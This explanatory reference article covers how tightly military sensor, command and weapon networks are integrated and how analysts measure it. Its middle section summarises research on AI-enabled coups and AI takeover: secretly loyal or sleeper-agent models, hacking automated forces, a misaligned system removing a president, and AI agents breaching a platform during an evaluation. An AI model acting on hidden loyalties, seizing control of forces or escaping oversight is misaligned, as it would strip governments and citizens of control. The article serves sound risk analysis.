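# Measuring how tightly military command and data systems are integrated

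## What do sensors, shooters and command nodes exchange when they are integrated?

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces, together with the people and systems that carry it out. Armed forces now do much of this work through data links and software that connect radars, satellites, aircraft, artillery and headquarters, many of them designed to work alone. The US Defense Department, or Pentagon, which has also used the name "Department of War" since September 2025, calls its effort to build these connections Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2).

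The early slogan was "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, that people now largely viewed this idea as unrealistic and unhelpful (*Defense Command and Control*, 2025). *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a 2026 paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise describes the seamless connection of any sensor, decider and weapon as more a vision than a reality, even after that year's American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Real forces are partly connected, and they differ in what they exchange over those connections.

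A sensor is anything that detects or follows objects, such as a radar, a satellite or a drone's camera. A shooter is a unit or machine that can attack a target with a missile, a gun, jamming or other means. A command node turns information into orders, and can be a headquarters, a single officer or a computer system. One machine can be all three. An F-35 fighter, for example, carries radar, weapons and a pilot. Heather Penney argues in a 2023 paper for the Mitchell Institute, an American airpower think tank, that the Air Force needs more such aircraft because they can find and attack a target when the network is down. When the sensor, command node and shooter are in different places, they have to send information and orders to each other.

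### One target, from detection to strike

Suppose an enemy truck carrying an anti-ship missile leaves a shed on a coast road, and nobody had planned to attack it that day. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in the edition before the May 2026 revision, divides the attack into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

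A patrolling drone with a radar tuned to moving vehicles finds the truck. The drone's crew passes on a rough position and a suspicion about what it is. A second sensor, perhaps a camera on another aircraft, then fixes the target by supplying a location precise enough for a weapon and enough detail for someone to say what the object is and whose it is. Identity can be harder to establish than location. Penney gives the example of the Su-27 fighter, which both allies and adversaries of the United States fly, so a crew that recognises the type still does not know whether to shoot.

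From then on the sensors maintain a track, a continuously updated record of where the object is and how it is moving. A track links a position to an identity, and that link is easily lost. If the truck drives into a tunnel and three trucks come out, the operators must fix the target again, or even find it again. Aircrews speak of keeping "custody" of a target. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) reports that the Air Force's 2026 revision added a formal definition of the term.

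When the track reaches a command node, the step called "target" begins. Staff compare the weapons within range, check the rules of engagement and the list of things they may not strike, estimate the harm to civilians, and obtain approval. The Air Force warns that this can be the longest step. The node then sends an order to the operator of the chosen weapon, who has to receive and understand it. Sending this order is called tasking because it directs a unit or machine to act, while the earlier messages only carried information. Some missiles also need updates on the target's position after launch, until their own radar can detect it. Finally, sensors observe the result, and staff use their report to decide whether to attack again.

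*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the timing of an air strike aimed at Saddam Hussein. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, someone reported that he was in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. its bombs had left a crater. Roughly four fifths of the hour had passed before the bomber changed course, which helps to explain why armed forces spend so much on moving and checking information faster. Faster transmission does not ensure that the original report is accurate, however. American troops captured Hussein alive that December, so he had either survived the strike or never been there.

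### The swivel chair

In many headquarters, data arrives from several systems on several screens, and an analyst reads it off one and types it into another. GAO uses the military's term for this, "swivel chair" analysis. HKS Student Policy Review's *Harnessing Data at the Speed of War* describes the same practice on a warship, where the captain and her staff transfer information by hand between the scores of separate systems they depend on, which do not exchange data.

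Better software alone will not remove the causes of this arrangement. The data is in different formats and at different levels of secrecy, on networks that engineers deliberately keep apart. Contractors own some of the interfaces. The Pentagon also spent decades buying each system for its own performance, with less regard for whether it worked with the others, according to GAO's *Battle Management* (2023).

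When systems are integrated, software passes data from machine to machine, usually through an application programming interface, a standard way for one program to get data from another. GAO describes a case at US Central Command, which runs operations in most of the Middle East. Planners there used to collect the operational plan from one group and the supply figures from another, then combine them in documents and slides to see whether the plan was feasible. After engineers joined the two systems, a planner could see a supply problem on the screen and change the plan at once. Central Command also told GAO that data-sharing tools from the same series of experiments let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. This self-reported figure measures how much work passes through the headquarters, but not how many units take their orders from any particular system.

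Retyping data from one system into another is slow and introduces errors, but it also gives a person a chance to spot mistakes in the data. An analyst who copies a position by hand may notice that it lies in the middle of a lake. Engineers who connect the systems directly remove that chance unless they build a check to replace it.

### Seeing, recommending and ordering

"Integrated" can describe three depths of connection. In the shallowest, one unit sees another's data. For example, a radar aircraft detects a ship, and the track appears on a display in a fighter's cockpit. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) write in *Meaningful Human Command* that an AI system that fuses many sensors into a common picture for a commander may well influence the commander's thinking, but it neither recommends a course of action nor decides on one.

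At the next level of integration, a system recommends an action. It might rank the weapons available to strike the truck on the coast road and propose the nearest drone. A person then accepts, changes or ignores the proposal. At the deepest level, the system itself sends the order, and the unit or machine that receives it is supposed to act.

The Pentagon's requirements for CJADC2 cover all three. GAO lists 12 functions from an October 2024 document. They include keeping persistent tracks of targets, generating courses of action and selecting the best, and issuing mission-type orders, which state the result a commander wants and leave the method to subordinates. One function includes directing allied forces. A programme's managers could truthfully report that integration had advanced even if they had made great progress on tracking targets but none on issuing orders.

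Two forces can look identical on a network diagram but differ in who can order what. For example, two coastal forces might each have 100 missile launchers in ten batteries of ten, with every track shown on every launcher's screen. In the first force, battery commanders decide when to fire, and headquarters can send them only data. In the second, a program at headquarters can send a firing order to any launcher. Both forces have 100 connected launchers, but the number that a single node can order to fire is ten in the first and 100 in the second.

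American air operations show a similar contrast. In its doctrine, the U.S. Air Force expects scattered command nodes to exchange target data over common links, such as the Link 16 radio network, well enough to work as one integrated system. But the same doctrine lets the air commander redirect only those forces that superiors have placed under his control. For any others, the commander they belong to should approve the request, even though all the forces may be looking at the same target. This limit is a rule about who may send an order, though, not a technical barrier that stops the order from going through.

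Sharing more data can move decisions towards the centre or away from it. Hepworth and colleagues describe command arrangements by whether the right to decide lies with a few people at the top or with many below. They see the growing supply of data pushing armed forces towards the second arrangement, because no small group can handle it all. A battery commander with a good picture of the situation has less need to wait for instructions, but a headquarters with the same picture has less need to leave matters to the battery. The technology permits both, so the choice is visible only in how orders flow.

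Commanders were also sending orders to large forces from one place before any of this software existed. For planned operations, an air headquarters issues an air tasking order, which normally covers all joint air operations in a theatre for 24 hours. Detailed planning begins about 72 hours before the order takes effect, and five such orders are usually at different stages, from early strategy to the assessment of results. The node that produces the order is a large staff of planners, intelligence specialists and lawyers, and aircrews carry it out. An automated system with the same reach would put far fewer people between the plan and the strike.

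### Indicators and the property behind them

Nobody outside a force, and perhaps nobody inside it, can directly observe how many shooters a given system could order into action. Analysts have to use indicators, which are observable things that should rise and fall with the property of interest. Interoperability is an older example. An official definition from 1996, reproduced by the National Academies, describes it as the ability of forces to provide services to one another and to use those services to operate effectively together. Because that ability can't be measured directly, analysts at CNA, a research organisation that works with the US Navy, counted the errors on data links. CNA's *Navy Interoperability* describes this work. An error count is a fair indicator as long as analysts remember that two ships that exchange almost nothing will also make very few errors.

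Four indicators are the obvious candidates for the tightness of a military network:

- Programme milestones are the dates on which officials declare that a joint command-and-control capability has reached some stage.
- Data links are standard radio networks over which platforms exchange formatted messages, and one can count the platforms that carry them.
- Shared software is a single platform, such as the Maven Smart System in the United States, through which several services or commands view data, plan or send orders.
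- Remote updates are software changes that an organisation sends and installs over a network, and one can ask how fast they arrive and how many machines they reach.

Each is easier to observe than the flow of orders, but can rise for years while the number of shooters that any one system can task stays the same.

### Who buys the system and who gives the orders

American law divides responsibility for a force between the military departments and the combatant commands, which makes the indicators harder to interpret. The Army, Navy and Air Force departments recruit, train and equip units and manage the purchase of their equipment. (The Marine Corps belongs to the Navy department and the Space Force to the Air Force department.) They provide those units to the combatant commands, the joint commands that conduct operations. The chain of command runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense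 to the combatant commanders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the subject. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, may pass orders along that chain but does not command any forces. Another Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2026), on the Defense Department's structure, lists 11 combatant commands, seven for regions and four for functions such as transport and cyber operations. The U.S. Code gives each commander "authoritative direction over all aspects of military operations" by the forces assigned to the command, unless the President or the Secretary directs otherwise.

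Different people decide what a destroyer can connect to and what it does. The Navy chooses its radar, radios and combat software and trains its crew. When the ship operates in the western Pacific, its orders come from US Pacific Command, which was called Indo-Pacific Command until the Pentagon restored the older name in June 2026 (Simkins, 2026, *Fair winds, INDOPACOM*).

Each side has also built its own data systems. GAO gives examples from eight of the 11 combatant commands, including the Joint Fires Network in the Pacific, a prototype that gives commanders a shared picture of targets, along with tools to plan strikes across the services. The three military departments run separate projects: the Advanced Battle Management System in the Air Force, Project Convergence in the Army and Project Overmatch in the Navy. The Secretary's office sets policy and runs joint experiments, but when GAO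 reported in April 2025, the Pentagon had no framework for guiding all these investments or measuring their progress. Officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their own projects contributed to CJADC2. It is therefore hard to tell from one service's purchase whether a joint commander can send orders through the system, or from one command's new tool what the other ten can do.

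Spending on combatant commands is hard to track because it typically flows through the military departments. The Congressional Research Service has found no public way for Congress to track it directly. Special Operations Command and Cyber Command are partial exceptions because Congress gave them unique legal authorities.

*Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the 12th combatant command. A bill before the Senate would create a similar body by law, called the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. Hegseth's plan was still taking shape in early December, when *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on the memo that set the timetable.

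## Why would one system able to task large forces matter for AI takeover?

An order to strike a target passes through many people, any of whom can refuse to carry it out. Researchers who study AI risk ask what would happen if software did most of these people's jobs. Some worry about AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and gain so much power that people can no longer stop them. Others worry about AI-enabled coups, in which one person or a small group uses AI systems to seize a state illegally. Both groups pay attention to armed forces because a government that cannot count on its own forces has little chance of stopping a takeover or a coup.

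### The people a coup needs

Anyone who wants to seize power with an army has to persuade part of it to help and the rest to stand aside. In the podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, explained how plotters do this, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. In Singh's account, soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to convince each unit that the others have already joined. Plotters capture radio stations to spread that message. Some call the senior officers to a meeting, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anybody objects.

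The same expectations protect an established government. Officers who dislike it still assume that their colleagues would arrest anyone who tried to overthrow it. Military coups are rarely even attempted in mature democracies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) attributes this to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their belief that other soldiers are loyal too.

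*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways in which soldiers and police restrain a government. They can refuse particular orders, and they can overthrow a government that mistreats them or the people they come from, or let others overthrow it. Disobedience has also mattered outside domestic politics. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recount that in September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Procedure required Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov to notify his superiors of an attack, but he correctly declared a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missiles.

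Soldiers' refusal to help seize power is not a dependable check everywhere. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and in each of them enough people cooperated for the coup to succeed. Automation would therefore make the most difference in countries where soldiers are now least likely to cooperate.

### Machines that obey one person

Davidson and colleagues, writing in April 2025, have in mind AI far more capable than the systems of that time. It would outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could run robots and drones well enough to replace soldiers. If an officer orders such a system to surround the parliament, it will do so unless its designers have made it refuse. Existing military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for checking that those instructions are legal. If an army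 removed the operators without building that check into the software, its orders would go unchecked.

Machines with singular loyalty openly obey one leader or a small group. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can cite that role to justify demanding such loyalty. Davidson told Filan that drones have never checked whether an order was lawful, so a president could insist on keeping it that way. Davidson thought a robot army under one person's orders would go against the intention of the US Constitution, but he was not confident that the text rules it out.

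An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the armed forces but follows someone else's hidden instructions. Davidson and colleagues think the person most likely to create one is an executive at a leading AI company. If AI systems do the company's research, the executive could have them build the loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then build it into the next, until some of these models designed or ran military systems. The evidence for this is still thin. Researchers have trained "sleeper agent" models that hide their aims until they can act on them, but Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that such deception was basic, easy to discover, and very difficult to slip into a prominent model unnoticed. They expect later models to hide loyalties better, though they accept that detection will also improve.

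Their third concern is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most powerful AI. Davidson told Filan that exclusive access is a less certain route to power on its own. Its most obvious use would be to get machines loyal to those few people into the army, either through political advice or through technical help in hiding the loyalty. It could also help someone hack machines that were previously loyal to the state. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that hacking would appeal to foreign enemies in particular, because other forms of attack only weaken an army, while a cyberattack on an automated one could also give them control of it.

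The same argument applies when no person is in charge. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) lists the AI system itself, along with insiders and people who obtain access illicitly, among those who could run a coup without the many conspirators that plotters used to need. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI): a misaligned AGI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, may take power for itself, while an obedient one gives the people who control it more power than anyone can safely hold. Davidson described to Filan how the second outcome could lead to the first. A president who wrongly believes that an AI system is loyal gives it control of a robot army and stages a coup, and the system later removes the president. An openly misaligned system would be less dangerous in this respect, because no sensible leader would arm it.

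### How few machines could be enough

Plotters would not need to control every machine. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Filan doubted that a third of an army could beat the other two thirds. Davidson agreed that the smaller side would lose if everyone on the larger side knew they were united, but said that if they are unsure of one another, a minority that moves first and looks like the winner may meet no resistance. In an automated force, he thought it would be enough for 10% of the machines to be secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a crisis.

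The 10% is an illustration from a conversation, not an estimate. The historical plotters could rely on other soldiers' fear, confusion and inertia, whereas a machine will hold back only if its software makes it. Designers may well want that behaviour, since a drone that does nothing when the legal position is unclear seems safer than one that picks a side. Across a whole force, though, the same rule would remove resistance to any minority willing to act. Davidson and colleagues add that a head of state who could not make the machines carry out a coup might still be able to stop them from opposing one.

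A system that only displays information or recommends actions can also matter if enough people depend on it, because some plots might not involve orders to machines. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that still consists mostly of people, nearly all of whom consult the same AI adviser because it is the best available. A few officers hack the adviser so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. If Singh is right about how coups work, this would serve the same purpose as capturing a radio station, and be more effective.

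### One supplier behind many weapons

Davidson told Filan that he knew of no weapons maker that had used its own products to take over a country that bought them, and gave two reasons: the company would need soldiers to operate the weapons, and it would have to conspire with the army's other suppliers. Autonomous weapons remove the need for soldiers. The need to conspire could also shrink if one AI developer moves so far ahead that every defence contractor has to use its models to stay competitive. An army might then buy its drones, tanks and radios from a dozen companies and still depend on a single developer.

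A single hidden loyalty or honest mistake in that developer's models could spread to all the weapons the models help design. If the models reuse the same software and techniques in most of their designs, an attacker who finds a few vulnerabilities may be able to compromise most of the weapons. The developer might also be the only organisation with enough expertise to inspect its own models.

Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy autonomous weapons from several providers, so that no single provider could enable a coup by subverting its own weapons. They also want the design work to use AI from more than one developer, since having many contractors offers little protection if they all use the same model. They acknowledge that a single national AI project could invest more in safety, protect its models better from foreign theft and face less pressure to race. Using several suppliers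 may also give an attacker more ways in, although each would give access to a smaller part of the force.

### Losing control by degrees

People can also lose control of a force without anyone planning to take it from them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how this could happen through a series of small, sensible decisions, each of which saves time or money. Once AI sets the pace of operations, people need still more AI to keep up, and they gradually lose the skills to do the work themselves. In the end, a government still has the legal authority to switch the systems off, but doing so would leave the country weaker than its rivals.

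Fujimoto and Benz expect that as military leaders compare human operators with faster and possibly cheaper machines, keeping the humans will come to look irresponsible. Human supervision also becomes impractical as operations grow more complex and opaque. They suggest that each country may even benefit if its adversaries keep people in control, because it has more to fear from a fully autonomous enemy.

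War could speed this up. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) studies civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers don't fight each other directly. After years of fighting, a state may be short of officers and officials and turn to AI systems to replace them. It might then give those systems sensitive information, the power to issue commands and the freedom to act without a person's approval. A misaligned system could use the information to understand its situation and the power to issue commands to pursue its own goals, and people could take longer to notice warning signs because they would no longer be approving its actions.

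Kempkey and colleagues call loss of control the most speculative part of their paper and put no probability on it. Their argument assumes that such states will have highly capable AI and will fear defeat more than an unreliable system. They concede that war could instead make commanders more cautious about new technology, since a failure in battle can be disastrous.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it even if no AI system gains it. By that definition, a general loses some control when brigades cannot move because the planning software has failed, even though the software has no goals of its own. Dependence on a shared system is therefore a problem even with ordinary software, well before anyone builds the kind of AI that Davidson and colleagues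 describe.

### How much depends on the military network?

Some ways of taking power involve the existing armed forces, and others avoid them. Davidson and colleagues describe the first five in this table, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe the last.

| Route | How it would work | Need for a connected force |
|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal machines | A leader orders autonomous forces to carry out a coup | Many machines must obey that leader |
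| Secretly loyal machines | Someone outside the chain of command activates a hidden loyalty | Many machines must contain the compromised AI |
| Hacking | An attacker seizes some machines and disables others | Shared vulnerabilities make this easier |
| Secret build-up | Automated factories produce a new private force | None |
| Political takeover | A leader uses AI advice, surveillance and propaganda to remove checks on his power | None |
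| Unleashed AI agent | An AI system hacks civilian robots and uses them to spread biological weapons | None |

A country with poorly connected forces could still be taken over by one of the last three routes, so a low score on every measure of integration would not show that it was safe. But integration could affect whether such an attempt succeeded. A government would probably use its armed forces to stop a private drone army, and an attacker who could disable or misdirect those forces through one system would need a much smaller drone army.

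Integration might also make a force easier to supervise. A shared system can record every order in one place, whereas an investigator would struggle to reconstruct the same history from radio calls and separate databases. Kempkey and colleagues accept that AI could improve record-keeping and reduce corruption, and that people might keep the power to audit and override it. Machines might also refuse unlawful orders more reliably than soldiers, who have taken part in many coups. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse such orders. They also want autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch, hard-coded so that it does not depend on how a neural network behaves.

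How well these safeguards work depends on who controls them. Records are of little use if the main suspect can edit them, or if one company supplies both the system and the software that monitors it. A remote off-switch could even help a coup if one person held it, because that person could use it to stop the rest of the army from intervening.

Another fair objection is that today's machines cannot do what the argument requires. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that military systems were neither autonomous enough nor widespread enough for a hacker to stage a coup with them. Ukrainian units have since used drones that coordinate a strike among themselves after an operator designates the target, but Kempkey and colleagues report no operational swarm that selects and attacks targets without any human input. Fujimoto and Benz consider even the most advanced models not ready for high-stakes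 military use. Steckler (2026), in an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, expects trust in AI systems to determine how widely armed forces use them, in which case unreliable models may spread slowly.

AI has improved faster at hacking than at replacing soldiers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Kempkey and colleagues cite the incident as a recent case of lost control. It is relevant to scenarios in which an attacker takes over military machines, though it didn't involve weapons. Armed forces choose their networks and suppliers years before they know which AI will run on them. Once one system can task most of a force with a person's approval, removing the approval may take only a change in software or policy. That is a reason to measure integration before machines can replace soldiers.

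### Four conditions for a dangerous tasking system

These arguments suggest that a system for tasking forces would be dangerous if it met four conditions together: wide reach, orders that people carry out or machines execute without a separate human decision, common control, and weak fallback. This reference combined the conditions into a test, but the reasons for each come from the works above. The coastal force with 100 missile launchers in ten batteries can illustrate the test.

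A system's tasking reach is the share of a force's shooters it can send orders to. Suppose a force has ten batteries of ten launchers each. A plotter who captures the program at headquarters gains ten launchers if it can order only one battery to fire, and could still face the other 90, but may gain the whole force if it can order all ten batteries. Wide reach alone is not new. An air tasking order also has it, but people write that order and carry it out.

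It therefore matters whether the program's orders take effect without a separate human decision. If each battery commander has to confirm an order to fire, the plotter needs ten officers to agree. The coup then depends again on people who may refuse, provided they actually consider the order before confirming it.

A system is under common control when the same model, operator, credential or update path governs it everywhere it runs. If ten teams had built the ten batteries' software separately, a plotter might need ten hidden loyalties or ten break-ins, but one is enough if every battery accepts updates from the same office. This is true whether the plotter is a commander, an engineer, a foreign hacker or the model itself.

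Fallback is the force's ability to reject the shared system's orders or to keep fighting without it. Crews who can switch their launchers to local control can stay out of a coup or resist it, and Davidson's 10% would succeed only if the other 90% did nothing. Fallback also protects against gradual dependence, because a government is more likely to shut down a suspect system if its army can fight without it.

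The test would miss some dangers, such as the hacked adviser, which has no tasking reach because it sends no orders but could still help a coup succeed. The test also doesn't set a percentage at which reach becomes "large", because there is no agreed figure. Sixty soldiers were enough in Dahomey because nobody stopped them. A few hundred armed drones in the capital might be more useful to a plotter than a fleet of submarines at sea. It takes fewer machines to surround a presidential palace than to hold a large country against an army that fights back. Davidson and colleagues propose that no individual should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup, which defines the limit by its effect. To judge a reach of 10% or 50%, an analyst would have to know which forces it includes and what the others could do in response.

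## How can the tightness of a military network be measured?

Military analysts were already asking for a way to measure the connections between command systems in 1983, when Presson wrote that interoperability would never be a useful field of study until someone defined it in numbers. Kasunic and Anderson repeated the complaint in *Measuring Systems Interoperability* (2004), a survey for the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-sponsored research centre. They knew of good work on individual cases but of no method for tracking interoperability across the armed forces.

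Tightness is hard to measure partly because the word can mean several things. Kasunic and Anderson reproduce a speech from 2000 in which Robert Nutwell, a Pentagon official, distinguished compatible, interoperable and integrated systems. Compatible systems do not interfere with each other. Interoperable systems exchange services, but each can work alone. An integrated system loses much of its function when the exchange stops, as an air defence missile does without the radar that finds its targets. An engineer could test for integration in Nutwell's sense by cutting a link and seeing what stops working. This test would show how far a missile battery depends on a distant radar, but not whether anyone at the radar can order the battery to fire.

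### From floppy disks to shared databases

Levels of Information Systems Interoperability (LISI) is the Pentagon's scale for comparing information systems. The research organisation MITRE began work on it with two military groups in 1993. At level 0, people carry data between isolated machines on disks or paper. At level 1, an electronic connection carries simple products such as voice, e-mail or tactical data link messages. At level 2, systems exchange richer files, such as maps with overlays. At level 3, they share databases and a common picture of the battlefield. At level 4, they also share applications, and an event in one place can update databases around the world.

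Assessors score a system from a questionnaire about its procedures, applications, infrastructure and data. The system's overall level is the lowest of these four scores, so a system at level 3 on procedures and infrastructure but level 2 on applications and data counts as level 2. Two systems together are expected to work at the lower of their overall levels. Assessors then compare the developers' technical choices, such as file formats and message standards, and may find that the pair actually works at a different level. A November 2003 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff made these assessments mandatory for a wide range of new and existing systems, although Kasunic and Anderson still called the model immature.

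A system's LISI level is not a reliable guide to how dangerous its connections are, because LISI ranks systems by how sophisticated their exchanges are, and an order needs very little sophistication. A headquarters can use a voice radio, which is at level 1, to order a battery to fire. Two staffs may share a database at level 4 without either having any authority over the other's units.

The scale also covers only machines, not the people who use them. Kasunic and Anderson give the example of two operators with identical transmitters on the same frequency, one of whom speaks only English and the other only Arabic. Their equipment is compatible, but they can't work together. Kasunic and Anderson also warn that interoperability can give an attacker access to many different systems and help an attack spread quickly, so a higher level is not always better.

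*The Interoperability Score* proposes a method that starts from a mission. Its example is a chain of six activities that runs from strategic surveillance through tactical surveillance to a command authority and a shooter, then returns to tactical surveillance. The method counts people and organisations as systems, so the analyst measures the headquarters too. Ford's dissertation at the Air Force Institute of Technology relates interoperability to success against an opponent, with precision strike among its examples. It also shows that scales with levels are a special case of his more general measure. Both methods take the mission into account, but an analyst who scores one chain at a time could easily miss that 40 chains run through the same headquarters.

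### Who holds the right to decide

The *NATO NEC C2 Maturity Model*, which a NATO research group published in 2010, covers the organisational side of the problem (NEC stands for network-enabled capability). It uses three dimensions to describe how a "collective", such as several national contingents or a mixture of troops and aid agencies, works: how many decisions the members hand over to the collective, who interacts with whom, and how widely information is distributed.

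The group placed five approaches to command in this space. Under *conflicted* command, the members share nothing and each runs its own forces. Under *de-conflicted* command, they divide up the area, the tasks or the time to stay out of each other's way. Under *coordinated* command, they link their separate plans, and under *collaborative* command, they write one shared plan and fit their own plans to it. *Edge* command is at the far end. Nobody formally allocates decisions, and well-informed units organise themselves around each task and reorganise when the situation changes.

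A collective's maturity level describes how many of these approaches it can use. At level 2 it can only de-conflict, while at level 5 it can use any approach from de-conflicted to edge, recognise which one suits the situation, and switch in time. The NATO group tested its ideas on cases including Hurricane Katrina and the operations in Bosnia and Kosovo, and on experiments in which players had to pool scattered facts. When the experimenters made the problem harder, edge teams lost less of their performance than hierarchies did.

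The NATO scale therefore runs almost opposite to the danger Davidson and colleagues describe, which is a force in which one person or program decides. At the far end of the scale, many people decide. Even a high level is not reassuring, because a collective at level 5 can still choose a more centralised approach on a particular day. The first dimension is more useful on its own, but it covers how much the members give up, not who receives it. Ten battery commanders could hand their firing decisions to a committee of all ten or to a single program, and an assessor might put both arrangements at the same point on that axis.

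Members may also agree to an approach and then be unwilling to carry it out, which the NATO group treats as a failure to implement. Observed behaviour is therefore better evidence than a signed agreement. *Measuring Dimensions of Command and Control Using Social Network Analysis* (2009) takes an earlier version of NATO's three dimensions and measures each one numerically, based on who communicates with whom. Analysts can then plot where a real organisation sits and how its position shifts over time and between functions. Hepworth and colleagues note that most armed forces combine centralised and decentralised command to suit the circumstances, so some movement is to be expected.

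### Counting links and routes

Network analysts draw a force as a graph, with a node for each sensor, headquarters or weapon and a link wherever one node can send something to another. The simplest measure is the share of possible links that exist. Kasunic and Anderson give it as a connectivity index, k / (n(n − 1)), where n is the number of nodes and k is the number of links, with a two-way link counted here as two.

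The coastal force from earlier has 11 nodes, counting its ten batteries and its headquarters. Suppose headquarters exchanges messages with every battery, but the batteries cannot reach one another. The network then has 20 of 110 possible one-way connections, so the index is 0.18. If engineers link every battery to every other, the index rises to 1, but the number of batteries that headquarters can order to fire stays the same.

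A variation is to count the sensor-shooter pairs in which the sensor's data can reach the shooter. This is the obvious way to measure progress towards "every sensor-to-every shooter". It excludes links that have little to do with attacking a target, but, like the index, it doesn't measure who can give orders to whom.

Other measures describe how unequal the nodes are. Centralisation compares the best-connected node with the rest. It is 1 when every link runs to a single hub, as in the original coastal force, and 0 when every node has the same number of links. Betweenness is the number of shortest routes between other nodes that pass through a given node. Before the engineers link the batteries to one another, headquarters lies on the shortest route between all 45 pairs of batteries. Afterwards, its betweenness and the force's centralisation both fall to 0.

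The force has become less centralised in one respect, because the batteries can keep sharing tracks if an enemy destroys headquarters. But if a program at headquarters could previously order all ten batteries to fire, it still can. An analyst who relied on these two measures would report that this danger had gone.

The confusion comes partly from mixing links that carry tracks with links that carry orders. A graph of orders alone is clearer, but betweenness can still be misleading in a different way. A headquarters that only sends orders has a betweenness of 0, because it does not lie between any other nodes. A relay station that passes the orders on has a high betweenness, even though nobody there decides anything. The relay would interest an attacker who wanted to block or forge orders. A better way to measure how much of the force headquarters commands is to follow the arrows outwards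 from it and count the shooters at the end.

### Loops that end in a strike

Cares (2006), in *Distributed Networked Operations*, introduced a combat model that accounts for what each node does. A sensor detects a target and reports to a command node, the command node directs a shooter, and the shooter attacks the target. These four links form a loop. Deller, Bowling and colleagues (2009), in *Applying the Information Age Combat Model*, explain that a force can affect only targets that belong to a complete loop, so it makes sense to look for a measure based on loops.

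To calculate Cares's measure, an analyst writes the network as a square table with one row and one column for each node. An entry is 1 if the row's node has a link to the column's node, and 0 otherwise. The score is the table's largest eigenvalue, λ. Informally, the number of different routes that follow the direction of the links grows on average by a factor of λ with each additional step. In a network without loops, every route eventually reaches a dead end and λ is 0.

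With one sensor, one command node, one shooter and one target, there is only one way to continue around the loop, so the number of routes never grows and λ = 1. If the network gains a second command node in parallel, the sensor reports to both nodes and either can direct the shooter. A lap still takes four steps, but it can now go through either command node, so the number of routes doubles every four steps. Therefore λ⁴ = 2, and λ is the fourth root of 2, or about 1.19.

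The score has gone up, but the force now depends less on any single command node. If an enemy destroys one, a complete loop remains and λ falls back to 1. In the original force, losing the only command node would have reduced λ to 0.

Suppose the original force had added a second shooter under the same command node instead of adding a second command node. It would again have two loops and a λ of 1.19, but the whole force would depend on one node, which would command twice as many shooters as before. A force with a spare command node therefore gets the same score as a force that depends on a single one. Cares proposed λ as a measure of combat power, and it can't also measure concentration.

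Deller and colleagues tested whether forces with a higher λ win more often. Each side in their simulation had seven sensors, three command nodes and seven shooters, and each sensor and shooter was linked to exactly one command node. The researchers found 42 meaningfully different ways to arrange such a force. They matched every arrangement against all 42, including itself, and ran each of the 1,764 pairings 30 times. The average chance of winning rose with λ, and a straight-line fit accounted for about 90% of the variation between arrangements. They reported that the other network statistics they considered, including betweenness, did not distinguish the 42 arrangements at all.

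In these forces, λ⁴ is the number of loops. The highest score was 2.28, which corresponds to 27 loops. It comes from putting five sensors and five shooters under one command node and one of each under the other two, since 5 × 5 + 1 + 1 = 27. If the sensors and shooters are spread as evenly as possible, there are 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 17 loops, and λ is only 2.03. Concentration alone doesn't guarantee a high λ, however. One of the arrangements with the lowest score, 1.82, is just as lopsided, but it has five sensors under one command node and five shooters under another, so most of the sensors report to a node with hardly any shooters.

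Neither side in the simulation could destroy a command node, which also protected concentrated forces from their main weakness. Deller and colleagues made this choice because losing a command node would usually make several other nodes useless, and they wanted all targets to have equal value. *Modeling the Information Age Combat Model*, a companion paper by Deller, Rabadi and colleagues, describes a featureless battlefield on which every detection, message and shot succeeds. *Improving C2 Effectiveness Based on Robust Connectivity*, a later chapter by Deller, Tolk and colleagues, is more cautious about λ and concludes that the best predictor combines λ with the network's robustness, broadly its tolerance of losses.

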